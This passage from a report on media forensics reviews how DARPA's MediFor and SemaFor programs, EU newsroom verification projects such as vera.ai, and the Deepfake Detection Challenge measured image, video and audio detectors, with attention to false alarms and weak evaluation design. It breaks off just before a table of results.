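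The best opt-in result also came from the Purdue and Milan team. Its entry declined 37% of the images and caught 47% of the fakes among the rest, again at a false alarm rate of 5%. That is a small improvement for declining so many images, and it may not come from opting out alone, because the team's two entries have different labels.

Specialized detectors could do much better on suitable material. On forgeries with an overall change of intensity, one detector had an AUC of 0.928, but it returned a result for only 32% of the images. An analyst would need many such detectors and a reliable way to choose among them, which the teams that combined indicators were meant to provide.

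Localization was much weaker. If a tenth of a picture has been altered and a detector marks an area of the right size, an MCC of 0.247 means that only about a third of the marked area is in the right place, even with NIST choosing the threshold. Good detectors were not necessarily good at localization. In 2018 the team with the best detection AUC, 0.83, scored only 0.15 on localization, where the best score was 0.26. The type of edit also mattered. In 2020 areas filled in by a GAN were easier to detect than most edits but the hardest of 24 operations to localize.

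The 2020 MediFor test also included Binghamton University's camera fingerprint method. For each of 11,288 pairs of images and cameras, the system had to determine whether the camera had taken the image. It had the best AUC, 0.872, and confirmed 67% of the true matches at a false alarm rate of 5%. On Flickr images in 2009, the method had confirmed 97.6% of true matches at a far lower false alarm rate. The manipulated images in the MediFor test probably explain some of the difference, and newer cameras may explain some too.

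### Finding an image's relatives

MediFor also tested whether software could reconstruct an image's history by finding related images. For the beach forgery, these would include the original photograph, the source of the polar bear and the intermediate versions. NIST mixed these images into a collection of up to two million, most of them from the internet.

In the first task, provenance filtering, the software returns a list of likely relatives. The main score is recall, the share of true relatives that appear among the first 300 results. In the second task, it arranges the relatives in a graph that shows which image came from which. NIST scores the overlap between this graph and the one in the editing log:

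$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times (\text{correct images} + \text{correct links})}{\text{all images and links in both graphs}}$$

If the true graph has four images and three links, and the software returns five images and four links, the two graphs contain 16 elements in total. If three of the returned images and two of the returned links are correct, the score is 2 × 5 / 16, or 0.63.

Three teams entered in 2018, when the collection had about a million images. The best recall was 0.90, which is impressive for a search that returns only 300 images. The best graph score was 0.57. On the separate scores for images and links, the leading system got 0.79 and 0.29, and another team got 0.77 and 0.05. The software could find related images but was poor at working out which were derived from which, and an investigator needs those links to know which version came first.

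In 2020 a joint team from the company Kitware and Columbia University led in both tasks. All three systems in the test had more trouble finding relatives of images with a single edit or with GAN edits. Fiscus and colleagues still described both tasks as challenging.

### Did the scores improve from 2017 to 2020?

A simple comparison of the best scores on the open images suggests a large early gain, followed by a standstill:

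| Task | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detection (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Image localization (MCC) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Splice detection (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Camera verification (AUC) | no test | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Some other scores rose. The best recall among the first 200 results in provenance filtering went from 0.69 in 2017 to 0.88 in 2018, and the video detection score rose from 0.59 in 2018 to 0.92 in 2020.

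The size of the early gain in image detection depends on which 2017 score is used. The first entries reached 0.69, but later entries reached 0.82 on the same images, almost as high as the best score on the new 2018 images. This may be why Lee and colleagues called the improvement slight. They also warned that the systems and datasets differed between the two years.

The datasets changed a great deal. In a trial set from 2016, each forgery had a single major edit. The 2017 test had chains of edits, and the 2018 test had more types of operation and four times as many images. The data producers added GAN edits and green-screen composites in 2019, and images for the studies of compression and social media in 2020. An AUC of 0.81 in 2020 could therefore reflect progress on a harder test, but it could also mean that detectors had stopped improving, or even that they had become worse at finding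 edits but better at recognizing compression.

The teams also changed. In the splice test, systems had to determine whether one image contained part of another. The best score fell from 0.77 in 2018 to 0.60 in 2020, but the number of teams fell from four to one, so the drop is weak evidence about what was technically possible.

Training data complicate the comparison further. The label of Mayachitra's best 2020 system includes "mfc171819", which suggests that the team trained it on the tests from the previous three years. If so, that was a legitimate use of released data, but the 2020 score partly measures familiarity with one group of data producers, an advantage that the first entrants in 2017 did not have.

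NIST could have separated these effects by running the same detectors on several years' tests, because a detector in a container still runs after its developers have stopped working on it. The 2020 results contain one accidental example. The best localization system has a label dated 8 March 2019, so more than a year later, no newer entry among the 21 that NIST had scored beat it.

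## SemaFor: judging meaning, source and intent

DARPA published its call for a successor program in August 2019, months before MediFor ended. According to DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), statistical detection had exposed some manipulations but could not keep up with the technology for making them. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019) reports that the agency would not accept proposals based on sensor noise patterns or fingerprints. That ruled out the Binghamton method, which won MediFor's camera test the following year.

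The new program, SemaFor, was meant to look for errors of meaning. DARPA's standard example was a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings. A GAN learns from photographs which visual patterns often occur together, but nobody gives it the rule that earrings usually come in pairs. Software can find other semantic errors only by comparing several media, such as a photograph and a caption that contradicts it.

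### The argument for looking at meaning

DARPA's case rested on an asymmetry. A forger has to get every detail right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a fake has 20 details that software can check, the generator gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and the software notices half of the errors. The chance of catching at least one error is

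$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.5)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

No single check works well, but together they catch most fakes. If the generator improves and gets only 1% of details wrong, the checks together catch about 10% of fakes.

The argument also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. If each check wrongly reports an error in 1% of authentic items, 20 checks will flag about 18% of them. Authentic news contains apparent contradictions, and software creates more when it misinterprets a picture or recording. DARPA knew about this problem. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, his slides for bidders, Turek (2019) asked for ways to recognize contradictions that come only from such software errors.

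### Three judgments about one story

Turek's slides illustrate the program's three tasks with an invented news story. In it, Bob Smith of NewsWire reports that a "vast, violent group" gathered at the US Capitol on a rainy day to protest cuts in Social Security. The story comes with an image, a video and an audio recording.

For detection, the software compares the story's media with each other. They all fit a protest, but nothing supports the word "violent", and in the recording a speaker welcomes a cheering crowd on "this beautiful spring day". For attribution, it compares the story with data on the claimed source. Smith normally covers technology, the vocabulary suggests another writer, and NewsWire uses pictures differently. For characterization, it flags the story as falsified with malicious intent, because of the many inconsistencies, the unsupported word "violent" and the false claim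 to come from a credible organization.

DARPA set these targets for the first and last of the program's three phases:

| Task | Input | Output | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | a story with its media | score for falsification | 80% detected, 10% false alarms | 90% detected, 5% false alarms |
| Attribution | the story and its claimed source | score for a false source | 80% detected, 10% false alarms | 90% detected, 5% false alarms |
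| Characterization, used to rank items for analysts | the story and the other results | degree of malice | 70% accuracy | 85% accuracy |

In attribution, a false alarm means rejecting a true byline. Test designers also have to decide which sources the software should be able to recognize, since recognizing a writer requires samples of their work. According to DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), the evaluator would coordinate with developers about the real or invented authors and organizations in the test data. This is reasonable, but it makes the task easier than an investigation in which the culprit could be anyone.

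Attribution can also mean identifying the generator that made an item. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Turek, explains that the US government cares who is behind a fake because its legal authority to respond may depend on who that is.

Even a detector that met the final target would produce mostly false alarms wherever fakes are rare, as in the earlier newsroom example.

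### Who did the work

DARPA (2021) named four teams to build the algorithms, led by Kitware, Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories led work on a prototype to combine the algorithms' output and explain it to analysts. Five other teams studied what forgers might do next. One of them, the chip company NVIDIA, supplied generators, and Google advised on threats to large internet platforms.

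The rules barred the evaluator from building detectors or the prototype. However, DARPA did not keep MediFor's separation between making the test material and scoring the results, and PAR Government initially led both in SemaFor.

Aptima, a Massachusetts company that specializes in human performance, later became the test lead. In May 2025, it announced a DARPA contract to find commercial uses for media forensics tools (Aptima, 2025). Aptima, which reports SemaFor's results, therefore has an interest in the tools' reputation, so its accounts of their failures are more persuasive than its praise.

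### Results across 111 tasks

Cassani and Bautista, in *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, a paper in the Journal of Information Warfare, cover 111 evaluation tasks in text, images, audio and video. Laura Cassani led the testing and now oversees the handover of SemaFor's tools to a private institute. Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations*, describe the results in more detail:

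| Material or task | Result |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images | strong |
| Images with pasted-in regions | 47% detected |
| Synthetic audio | strong, but weaker after laundering and for some generators |
| Deepfake video | 71% detected on average, with weaker results on newer generators |
| Characterization with simple labels, such as type of audience | strong for some systems |
| Characterization of intent, or of material in a misleading new context | poor |
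| Contradictions between media | the weakest area |

The systems did best on synthetic images and audio, where generators leave traces in the signal. They did worst at comparing media and interpreting intent, the abilities that set SemaFor apart from MediFor. Detecting pasted-in regions, one of the oldest problems in the field, also remained unsolved.

The two percentages are hard to interpret because Cassani and colleagues don't give the corresponding false alarm rates. Detecting 71% of deepfakes would be excellent at a false alarm rate of 1% and poor at 30%. Secrecy may be one reason for the lack of detail. Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* (2019) reports that DARPA planned to treat program activities as controlled technical information, which contractors may not share freely.

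Aptima also collected baselines from more than 300 people. They were correct about two-thirds of the time on manipulated images and 48% of the time on AI-generated text, slightly worse than guessing. The software did better than people on most tasks, which was one of DARPA's original aims.

Cassani and colleagues also tried prototypes with soldiers, police and journalists. DARPA had asked for a single score that combined detection, attribution and characterization, but combined scores confused users, especially when the underlying detectors disagreed. Users preferred to see the separate results, even conflicting ones, with an explanation of each. They also needed help choosing detectors, and many ran all of them.

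### Matching captions to photographs

In the Berkeley paper *Twitter-COMMs*, Biamby, Luo and colleagues (2021) built a detector for real photographs with false captions. They collected about 884,000 tweets with images about climate change, COVID-19 and military vehicles. To make false examples, they paired a tweet's text with either a random picture or the picture from the tweet with the most similar text. The second kind is harder to spot because the picture usually fits the subject.

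Their detector builds on CLIP, an AI model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, with similar lists for pictures and captions that belong together. The team multiplied the two lists element by element and trained a classifier on the result. They then tested it on automatic mismatches like those in the training data and on two SemaFor test sets in which people had introduced the inconsistencies by hand. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it detected:

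| Test set | False pairs | Unmodified CLIP | Berkeley detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mismatches | 13,276 | 74% | 80% |
| Handmade, news | 256 | 29% | 42% |
| Handmade, Twitter | 122 | 76% | 88% |

The detector beat DARPA's first-phase target of 80% on the Twitter set but fell well short of it on the news set. The Twitter data were hidden from the team, so they could not have tuned the detector on them directly. That set had only 122 false pairs, however, which gives the result a margin of error of about six percentage points. The detector probably did much worse on news partly because it had trained on tweets.

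Small substitutions were especially hard to detect. Among the automatic mismatches about military vehicles, the detector caught 78% when the picture came from a different subtopic but only 60% when it came from the same one. A propagandist trying to pass off one tank as another would choose a picture from the same subtopic.

### What DARPA released

In March 2024 DARPA counted "hundreds of analytics and methods" from MediFor and SemaFor, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). The public catalog is much smaller. Semantic Forensics' *About Analytic Catalog* (2024), last updated five days after that announcement, lists 17 components, and four of these are versions of one audio detector. Three others give an idea of the range:

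- **News sources.** News sites compress their pictures in distinctive ways. This program uses the compression settings to attribute an article to one of 30 outlets. It assumes that one of the 30 published the article, so it will give a wrong answer for any other site.
- **Synthetic faces.** This detector looks for the closest match to a questioned face among the faces that the generator StyleGAN2 can produce. A near-perfect match suggests a fake. It shows the match to the analyst, who can judge the resemblance directly.
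- **AI-written news.** J-Guard adds cues from journalistic style to existing detectors of AI text. In its developers' tests, deliberate attempts to evade it reduced performance by as little as 7% on average.

The news-source method may have had the most practical use. Kitware's *DARPA SemaFor* describes the company's own image algorithms as instrumental in uncovering Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated Western news sites, but gives no details of what the algorithms contributed.

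Compression settings are also the kind of low-level trace that DARPA had hoped to move beyond. Most of the catalog's components rely on traces or writing style, and none checks a caption against its photograph. The catalog's splicing detector dates from MediFor.

### Generators that get the details right

The founding argument predicted that statistical detection would become inadequate and that generators would go on making semantic errors. A test with NVIDIA bears on the first prediction. Before releasing its face generator StyleGAN3 in 2021, the company gave SemaFor teams a set of the generator's images and 27,000 unpublished photographs from the same collection as the generator's training data. The detectors had never trained on StyleGAN3 images. *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* (Luebke, 2021) reports an accuracy of up to 95% for one detector and an AUC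 of 0.999 for another, from Politecnico di Milano.

NVIDIA held back its StyleGAN3 image generator until detectors were ready, then released both on the same day, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. This gave defenders a head start, much like the early access that AI safety institutes now negotiate with developers. Some of the detectors looked for asymmetries in the generated faces, but others used correlations among pixels or tried to reconstruct how the generator worked, so statistical methods were evidently still useful. However, StyleGAN3 belonged to a family of generators that researchers had studied for years, so the result doesn't show that the detectors could recognize a different type of generator.

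The second prediction has held up less well. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an experiment in which people could no longer reliably distinguish authentic images, audio and video from the output of publicly available AI tools. People would presumably do better if mistakes such as mismatched earrings were still common. Software may detect errors that people miss, but generators keep improving, and their developers can fix any errors that are published.

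Semantic errors still had some value in 2025. *CO-SPY* (2025) presents a detector that combines cues such as the number of fingers on a hand with differences in pixel values. In tests that included 22 generators, its average accuracy was about 11% to 34% higher than that of existing detectors with the same training. DARPA had moved toward a similar combination. Its budget request for 2025, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, describes "semantic and statistical analysis algorithms".

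The founding argument is more convincing when the software compares an item with the outside world. A generator can make a flawless picture of a sunny street, but the picture is still wrong if it rained there that day. *MEG* (Sabir, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to unaltered photographs with false captions or locations. The system retrieves several related items from a reference collection and uses them together to check the claim. A better generator doesn't help the forger in these cases, because there is no synthetic image to improve. But a forger can also look up facts such as the weather, and the method needs reliable records of the event, which are scarce when the supposed event is a private conversation.

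Another method compares a video with a person's known mannerisms. Christodorescu and colleagues describe models that learn how one individual's head and face move from about an hour of authentic video, and can then distinguish that person from impersonators, deepfakes and deepfakes of impersonators. A face swap may copy a politician's features perfectly, but the movements still come from the actor underneath. The method is more practical for presidents than for private citizens because each person requires a separate video collection and model. It also needs improvement for unusual camera angles, and a forger could train a generator on the same hour of video.

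### Can software score intent?

Turek's slides define malicious intent as falsifying media to create a "negative real-world reaction". This definition depends on what the forger wanted, and a file contains at most indirect evidence of that. The same fake video of a speech can be satire on a comedy program and fraud when emailed to an investor.

In the protest example, most of the evidence for malice is also evidence that the story is false. A careless reporter who confused two events could produce the same contradictions. The false byline is better evidence of malice, because people rarely attribute a story to a news agency by accident, but a parody might also use a false byline.

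Testing is also difficult because the evaluator needs to know the right answer. The person who made a forgery can confirm that it is fake, but that person usually works for the program and has no wish to harm anyone, so the test contains no real malice to detect. An item is instead labeled "malicious" because of its role in a scenario, and a high score means that the software's answers match those of the scenario's author.

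Using real propaganda avoids the role-playing, but someone then has to infer the motive. *PropaInsight* (2024) divides propaganda into techniques, appeals to emotion and intent, and its dataset combines human annotations with synthetic examples. Annotators can point to the words that support their choice of technique or appeal, but their labels for intent are interpretations. If two experienced analysts agree on only 80% of items, a system that reaches DARPA's final target of 85% by matching one of them may have learned that analyst's habits.

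Specialists have tended to avoid the question of intent. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani and Yadav, 2022) lists "why" among the field's goals but covers only detection, localization and attribution. Aptima's results also suggest that intent is hard to judge, with good scores for some systems on audience labels but poor scores on intent. Kitware is now trying to move beyond fixed categories of intent, which may suit real cases better but will make the right answer even harder to define.

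Software can still help analysts decide what to examine first. It can identify an item's apparent audience, its emotional appeal and any false claim of authorship, and evaluators can check each against evidence. Judging whether the author meant harm requires knowing who published the item, where and with what explanation, so a test of intent would have to supply that information along with the file.

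## European programs: research consortia and tools for newsrooms

After REWIND, the European Commission funded verification tools that journalists could use on deadline. Three successive projects, InVID, WeVerify and vera.ai, built and extended the same free browser plugin. None had an evaluator like NIST, which scored all the MediFor teams on the same images. As a result, there is good evidence on who used the tools and what they liked, but much less on whether the detectors improved.

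### How an EU research grant works

The Commission first publishes a call, which describes a problem and invites proposals. One recent call, listed in GFMD's *Fighting against disinformation*, offered €3 million to €3.5 million in funding, with a September 2025 deadline. Research institutes, companies, news organizations, civil society groups and public bodies could apply, and the call encouraged cooperation with earlier EU projects.

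Applicants form a consortium that usually includes future users as well as researchers. InVID had nine members, including the Greek research center CERTH, a Spanish university, several software companies, the French news agency AFP and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). According to CORDIS, the EU covered the full costs of CERTH, the university and DW, but 70% of the costs of AFP and most of the companies.

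In return for funding, the consortium promises deliverables such as reports and software releases. Those CORDIS lists for vera.ai include a report on detection methods after 18 months, several releases of the verification tools and a final evaluation. The money usually lasts about three years, after which the partners need another grant or another way to maintain what they built.

### One plugin, three projects

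InVID, short for "In Video Veritas", ran from 2016 to 2018. In July 2017 it released a plugin to help journalists check videos from social media. The plugin splits a video into keyframes, still images that represent each scene, which the user can send to a search engine. If the search finds a copy that predates an event, the video can't show that event. This simple method works on the most common kind of false video, which *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes as real footage reposted in a misleading context.

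WeVerify took over the plugin in December 2018. Its plans included social network analysis and a public database of known fakes, according to CORDIS's *Digital solution to tackle online disinformation*. Both projects were "innovation actions", an EU grant type for work close to practical use. vera.ai was a "research and innovation action", and its researchers also worked on detectors for AI-generated images, audio, video and text. DW's *Completing vera.ai* stresses that the partners did not intend everything they made to become a finished product.

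| Project | Dates | EU contribution | Plugin users |
|---|---|---|---|
| InVID | 2016 to 2018 | €3.1 million | more than 9,800 in all |
| WeVerify | December 2018 to November 2021 | up to €2.5 million | 71,000 a month |
| vera.ai | September 2022 to October 2025 | €778,750 for the coordinator alone | more than 160,000 a week in early 2026 |

The user figures come from CORDIS, EU DisinfoLab and DW. They measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but people far beyond the consortia clearly used the plugin. The vera.ai project also received British and Swiss public money.

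The plugin survived partly because the same organizations kept applying. CERTH, AFP and DW belonged to all three consortia, and *vera.ai* (2022) notes that seven of the project's 14 partners had worked on WeVerify. Even so, vera.ai started more than nine months after WeVerify ended.

### Six rounds of testing

From October 2023 to July 2025, AFP led six test cycles of five to nine weeks each. Fact-checkers tried new versions of the tools on real cases, and AFP collected their complaints and examined the server logs. Developers then revised the tools. During the cycles, 443 people from outside the consortium registered for the advanced features. The project restricted these features to groups such as journalists and researchers, partly to keep forgers from using them to improve their fakes. DW and the European Broadcasting Union separately ran sessions with 52 testers, mostly on how to present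 and explain the tools' results.

AI image generators such as Midjourney became popular just after vera.ai began, so the project included the synthetic-image detector in every cycle. In an early demonstration at a journalism school in Lille, a photographer generated images in front of 160 students while some of them tried to detect the fakes with the plugin. The detector did worse on copies from social networks than on images taken directly from the generator, which was its main weakness.

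In January 2024, AFP and its partners tracked hundreds of online copies of several images, many of them about the war in Gaza. Detection became less reliable as people resized the images and their quality declined, so the team advised fact-checkers to look for the earliest copy. It also built an archive of every image that had scored at least 0.70, the project's usual threshold. When a user submits a degraded copy, the plugin can find the earlier version and show its score. The earlier version retains evidence that later copies have lost, but the archive could also pass a false alarm on to every copy of an authentic photograph.

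File formats also caused problems. Many websites now convert pictures to WebP, which compresses images more heavily than JPEG. When AFP converted known fakes from JPEG to WebP, the scores always fell, often below 0.70, even on detectors trained for WebP.

In an early survey, 30 people rated the plugin fairly useful but its clarity slightly below neutral, because many of them couldn't interpret the colored bar that showed its results. The developers replaced the bar with a gauge, a scale and a written explanation, and tested the new design with users before releasing it.

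### How accurate was the image detector?

The plugin's detector is a collection of algorithms. The main one available to users was LDM, from the University of Naples, named after the latent diffusion models whose images it is meant to recognize. In tests on 67 images in 2024 and 2025, LDM flagged no authentic photographs as fake, and in the later of these tests it caught about half of the fakes.

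The sixth cycle had a much larger test, with 336 authentic images and 535 fakes. LDM now caught only 17% of the fakes and flagged three authentic images. Newer algorithms caught far more. In July and August 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, tested the same algorithms on 1,345 authentic images and 1,346 fakes, with similar results:

| Algorithm | Fakes caught, AFP | False alarm rate, AFP | Fakes caught, VIGINUM | False alarm rate, VIGINUM |
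|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 17% | 0.9% | 20% | 2% |
| ITW RINE | 54% | 1.8% | 53% | 3% |
| ITW SPAI | 52% | 5.7% | 55% | 6% |
| DINO-multiGen | 65% | 5.7% | 65% | 5% |
| B-Free | 67% | 14.0% | 66% | 14% |

The AFP percentages here are calculated from the number of images flagged, because some published percentages don't match those counts. VIGINUM used a threshold of 0.70 and reported an AUC of 0.89 for both ITW RINE and ITW SPAI, the highest in its test.

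AFP prioritized a low false alarm rate, because a wrong accusation can damage a newsroom's reputation. LDM looks best by that standard, but its lead over ITW RINE in AFP's test was only three false alarms against six, which could easily be chance, and ITW RINE caught more than three times as many fakes. In VIGINUM's test, 94% of LDM's flags and 95% of ITW RINE's were correct, so an editor has about equal reason to believe a flag from either tool.

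These figures come from a test in which half the images were fake. If only 100 of 1,000 submitted images were fake, then at the same rates ITW RINE would correctly flag about 53 of them and wrongly flag about 27 real images, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

Both tests used images from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a public collection from the nonprofit TrueMedia.org, so some of the agreement probably comes from testing the same files. In VIGINUM's test, the Naples algorithms returned an error instead of a score for 12.6% of images, and CERTH's did so for 4.3%. Teyssou and colleagues don't explain how these errors affected the scores, whereas NIST reported a response rate for each MediFor detector. Some of these errors occurred because the Naples algorithms could not process images above two megapixels. Original photographs are often larger, which may have made it harder to follow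 the project's own advice to test the earliest copy.

### False alarms on genuine photographs

The team tested real news photographs for false alarms and found several among pictures from the *New York Times* and Reuters websites, which often convert images to WebP. An algorithm called ADM wrongly flagged a childhood photograph of Michelle Obama as fake. ADM caught more fakes than another algorithm, LDM, but the consortium kept it from ordinary users because of such errors.

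In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photograph of her rally in Detroit. An American academic project wrongly flagged the picture as AI-generated and took 24 hours to correct its mistake. One of vera.ai's experimental algorithms made the same error, but the public version of the plugin didn't include that algorithm.

The French broadcaster France 24 then used the plugin's result as a clue that the Harris photograph was unlikely to be AI-generated. The conclusion was correct, but the plugin provided little support for it. If an editor thinks an image is equally likely to be real or fake and LDM, with VIGINUM's rates, doesn't flag it, the chance that it is fake falls only from 50% to 45%. The plugin's designers intended it to expose fakes, not to confirm that a picture is authentic.

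AFP also examined the three authentic images that LDM had flagged in the large test. They showed a Turkish shooter at the Paris Olympics, an American in a Russian court and two women with a pro-Trump banner, and all were heavily pixelated. Teyssou and colleagues concluded that the images' authenticity was "not clearly demonstrated" and counted this in LDM's favor. That seems too generous to LDM, which did not flag earlier, sharper copies of the Olympic photograph. Poor image quality probably caused the error. AFP had not finished checking the other algorithms' false alarms, some of which may have similar explanations.

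Separate tools look for edits to real photographs, and they too made mistakes on AFP's own pictures. All three of the new AI methods flagged a photograph of the actor Gérard Depardieu in Marseille. AFP had added its logo, the photographer's name and a reference number before posting it, and the methods did not flag similar pictures without these additions. The methods were right that the pixels had been changed, but a fact-checker wants to know whether the scene is real.

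Two of the methods also flagged AFP's photograph of a Brazilian surfer who seemed to hover above the sea during the 2024 Olympics. The original file had been converted to JPEG from HEIF, a format promoted by Apple, which may explain the result. The software rated a joke version, with a shark in place of the surfboard, as less suspicious than the genuine photograph.

The same family of tools also had successes. Two of the tools exposed as fake a picture that appeared to show the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, tattooed with a portrait of Hitler, giving a Nazi salute. A forger had put Navalny's face on another man's body. Older forensic methods were inconclusive, but an image search also found a very similar original.

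### Video and voices

The deepfake video detector looked for face swaps and for faces that software had animated to copy another person's expressions. At a fact-checking conference in Seoul in June 2023, a speaker showed that it missed a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. Teyssou and colleagues attribute the failure to lip-syncing, a technique missing from the detector's training data. The developers then retrained the detector on face swaps and changed the interface to list the manipulations it could detect.

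Blurred faces in the background still caused false alarms, including in videos of a Kremlin ceremony and a Trump rally. In July 2025 the detector flagged two videos showing an injured Palestinian journalist after an attack on a café in Gaza. People online were already accusing her of staging the scene, but nobody suspected a face swap. AFP's testers strongly advised the editor in charge not to use the result as proof.

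Voice detection was worse. AFP tested the second version of a detector from Fraunhofer IDMT, a German institute that had also worked on REWIND. It fully or partly detected four of 17 synthetic recordings and wrongly flagged four of ten real ones. The samples are small, but a detector that flags a larger share of real recordings than fake ones is no use to a newsroom. The developers found that the detector performed much worse on real cases than on standard research datasets, and the project did not release it.

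The two groups of evaluators also disagreed about how the voice detector should present its results. Participants in the sessions run by DW and the European Broadcasting Union wanted a result for each short segment and clear information about uncertainty. They preferred to avoid red and green, because green can suggest that a recording is trustworthy. AFP recommended one overall score and traffic-light colors. It also wanted to remove the detector's theoretical false alarm rate from the screen, because such figures made users reluctant to rely on a tool. AFP had some reason to distrust the figure, which didn't match its own tests. But hiding it conflicts with the project's published design guidelines, under which developers should be open about error rates. A measured rate would have been more useful than either the theoretical figure or no figure.

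### What users valued

In June 2025, AFP launched a final survey at an international conference of fact-checkers, and 72 people had responded by the time of the report. About 83% were satisfied or very satisfied with the plugin. They rated the tools out of five:

| Tool | Rating |
|---|---|
| Keyframes from a video | 4.44 |
| Assistant that suggests suitable tools | 3.56 |
| CheckGIF, an animation comparing a forgery with the original | 3.51 |
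| Synthetic-image detector | 3.44 |
| Deepfake video detector | 3.22 |
| Location finder | 3.02 |

Most respondents already used the plugin regularly, and some worked for AFP or DW, which helped to develop it, so the ratings are probably higher than a random sample of journalists would give. How the tools ranked is more informative. The keyframe tool came far ahead, and 47 of the 72 respondents named it as the most useful feature in their daily work. It dates from the first of the three projects and helps users find evidence they can check themselves, but doesn't judge whether anything is fake.

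vera.ai's audio provenance tool, also well received, similarly matches passages in suspect audio to source recordings. In 2023 someone cut part of a speech by President Biden to make the rest sound incoherent, and AFP spent a couple of hours matching the fake to the original recording. The tool later found the matching passages in seconds. In another case it missed a two-second sentence because its developers had set a three-second minimum, but it found the sentence after they lowered the limit. Users still had to supply the likely source recordings, and some testers thought this cancelled out much of the time saved.

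Editors have good reason to prefer tools of this kind. They can show readers a matching original as evidence, whereas readers have to trust the software behind a detector's score. Media guidelines generally advise against relying on a detector alone, according to Teyssou and colleagues. AFP still published detector results in fact-checks, but mainly to support other evidence.

### National challenges in France and Britain

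In 2016 France's National Research Agency opened DEFALS, a challenge on detecting falsified images and videos. A challenge sets one problem for the teams that enter, whereas an EU consortium largely defines its own tasks. Retraint's *Automated detection of digital images falsifications* describes the DEFACTO team, which brought together the University of Technology of Troyes, the research school EURECOM and the company SURYS. The team received €399,964, about an eighth of the EU's contribution to InVID, for 42 months from February 2017.

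DEFACTO planned to build one detector from a mathematical model of how cameras record images and another with machine learning, then combine them. The camera model could help detect manipulations missing from the training data, while machine learning could find traces that nobody had modeled. Retraint argued that forensic evidence is credible only if the method makes very few errors, a standard that fits a court better than a newsroom sorting through tips.

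The British government has also organized a deepfake detection challenge and developed a framework for evaluating detectors. If the framework outlasts a single project, police forces and other buyers could use it to compare products from developers who have never worked together.

### The cost of having no common test

The EU projects were better than MediFor at getting tools to users. Journalists tried the tools on real stories, and their complaints led to clearer results, file uploads and more honest warnings. Their testing also found problems that a laboratory could easily miss, such as the effect of a news agency's logo.

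Nobody can trace the detectors' progress with confidence because the test images kept changing. LDM caught about half the fakes in one test and 17% in the next, but a few dozen images can't establish much. Teyssou and colleagues give examples of the deepfake video detector performing better after retraining but no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. NIST also changed its images from year to year, but its teams could compare their scores within each year.

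The evaluators were also close to the developers. AFP works on the plugin, and one of the report's two internal reviewers came from the university that built LDM. The evaluators still published many embarrassing results, including the failures of the voice detector. VIGINUM's test was a useful outside check, but it came in the last months of the project, too late for much further development under the grant.

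The lack of shared scores matters more as the number of projects grows. EDMO's *"AI Against Disinformation" Cluster* lists six EU projects besides vera.ai, including AI4Media, which CERTH also coordinated. Several of the six built verification tools. In *An arms race over disinformation* (Docter-Loeb, 2026), CERTH researcher Akis Papadopoulos said the team had to update its models continuously to detect newly generated images. After each update, the old error rates no longer apply to the tool journalists are using.

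By 2025, vera.ai had most of what it needed to test its tools regularly. Its algorithms ran behind one interface, and AFP had a script that could send them hundreds of images. Running the same images after every update would have shown whether a tool had improved, and adding new fakes each year would have shown whether it could handle the latest generators.

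## Whether detection kept pace with generation

Whether detection kept pace with generation depends on which files are tested. Detectors have had close to perfect scores on familiar generators for years. Their scores on new generators were poor in 2020 and fairly good by 2025. Files from either kind of generator are still difficult to recognize after people have compressed, edited and reposted them, and even the best detectors raise too many false alarms to screen a large platform.

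The results from MediFor and SemaFor aren't enough to tell whether detection kept pace with generation, because MediFor changed its tests every year and SemaFor published few error rates. Open challenges provide better evidence, and veterans of the two programs organized or entered some of them.

### The hidden test of 2020

In December 2019 Facebook (now Meta) and partners including Microsoft and several universities opened the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with $1 million in prizes. Entrants received 115,000 training videos made with paid actors. A public leaderboard showed each detector's accuracy on a test set. After the deadline, the organizers ran the entries on 10,000 other videos, some made for the project and some from the internet.

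Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the highest accuracy among 2,114 participants was 82.56% on the public test set but only 65.18% on the hidden videos. The winner on the hidden videos had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

Unlike the public videos, the hidden set included deepfakes from the internet, and the organizers had processed it with additional techniques. The drop in performance therefore shows that the detectors were fragile, but not whether the unfamiliar fakes or the processing contributed more. The top entries also made little use of the research funded by the early forensic grants. None used camera fingerprints or similar traces, and all five winners adapted the same family of general-purpose image-recognition networks.

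### Deepfakes that people had shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that were actually circulating. Most of the files came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free site where journalists, and later the public, could check suspicious items. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

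The team ran nine open-source detectors as released, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. It also tested 22 commercial detectors in their December 2024 versions. These are the AUCs:

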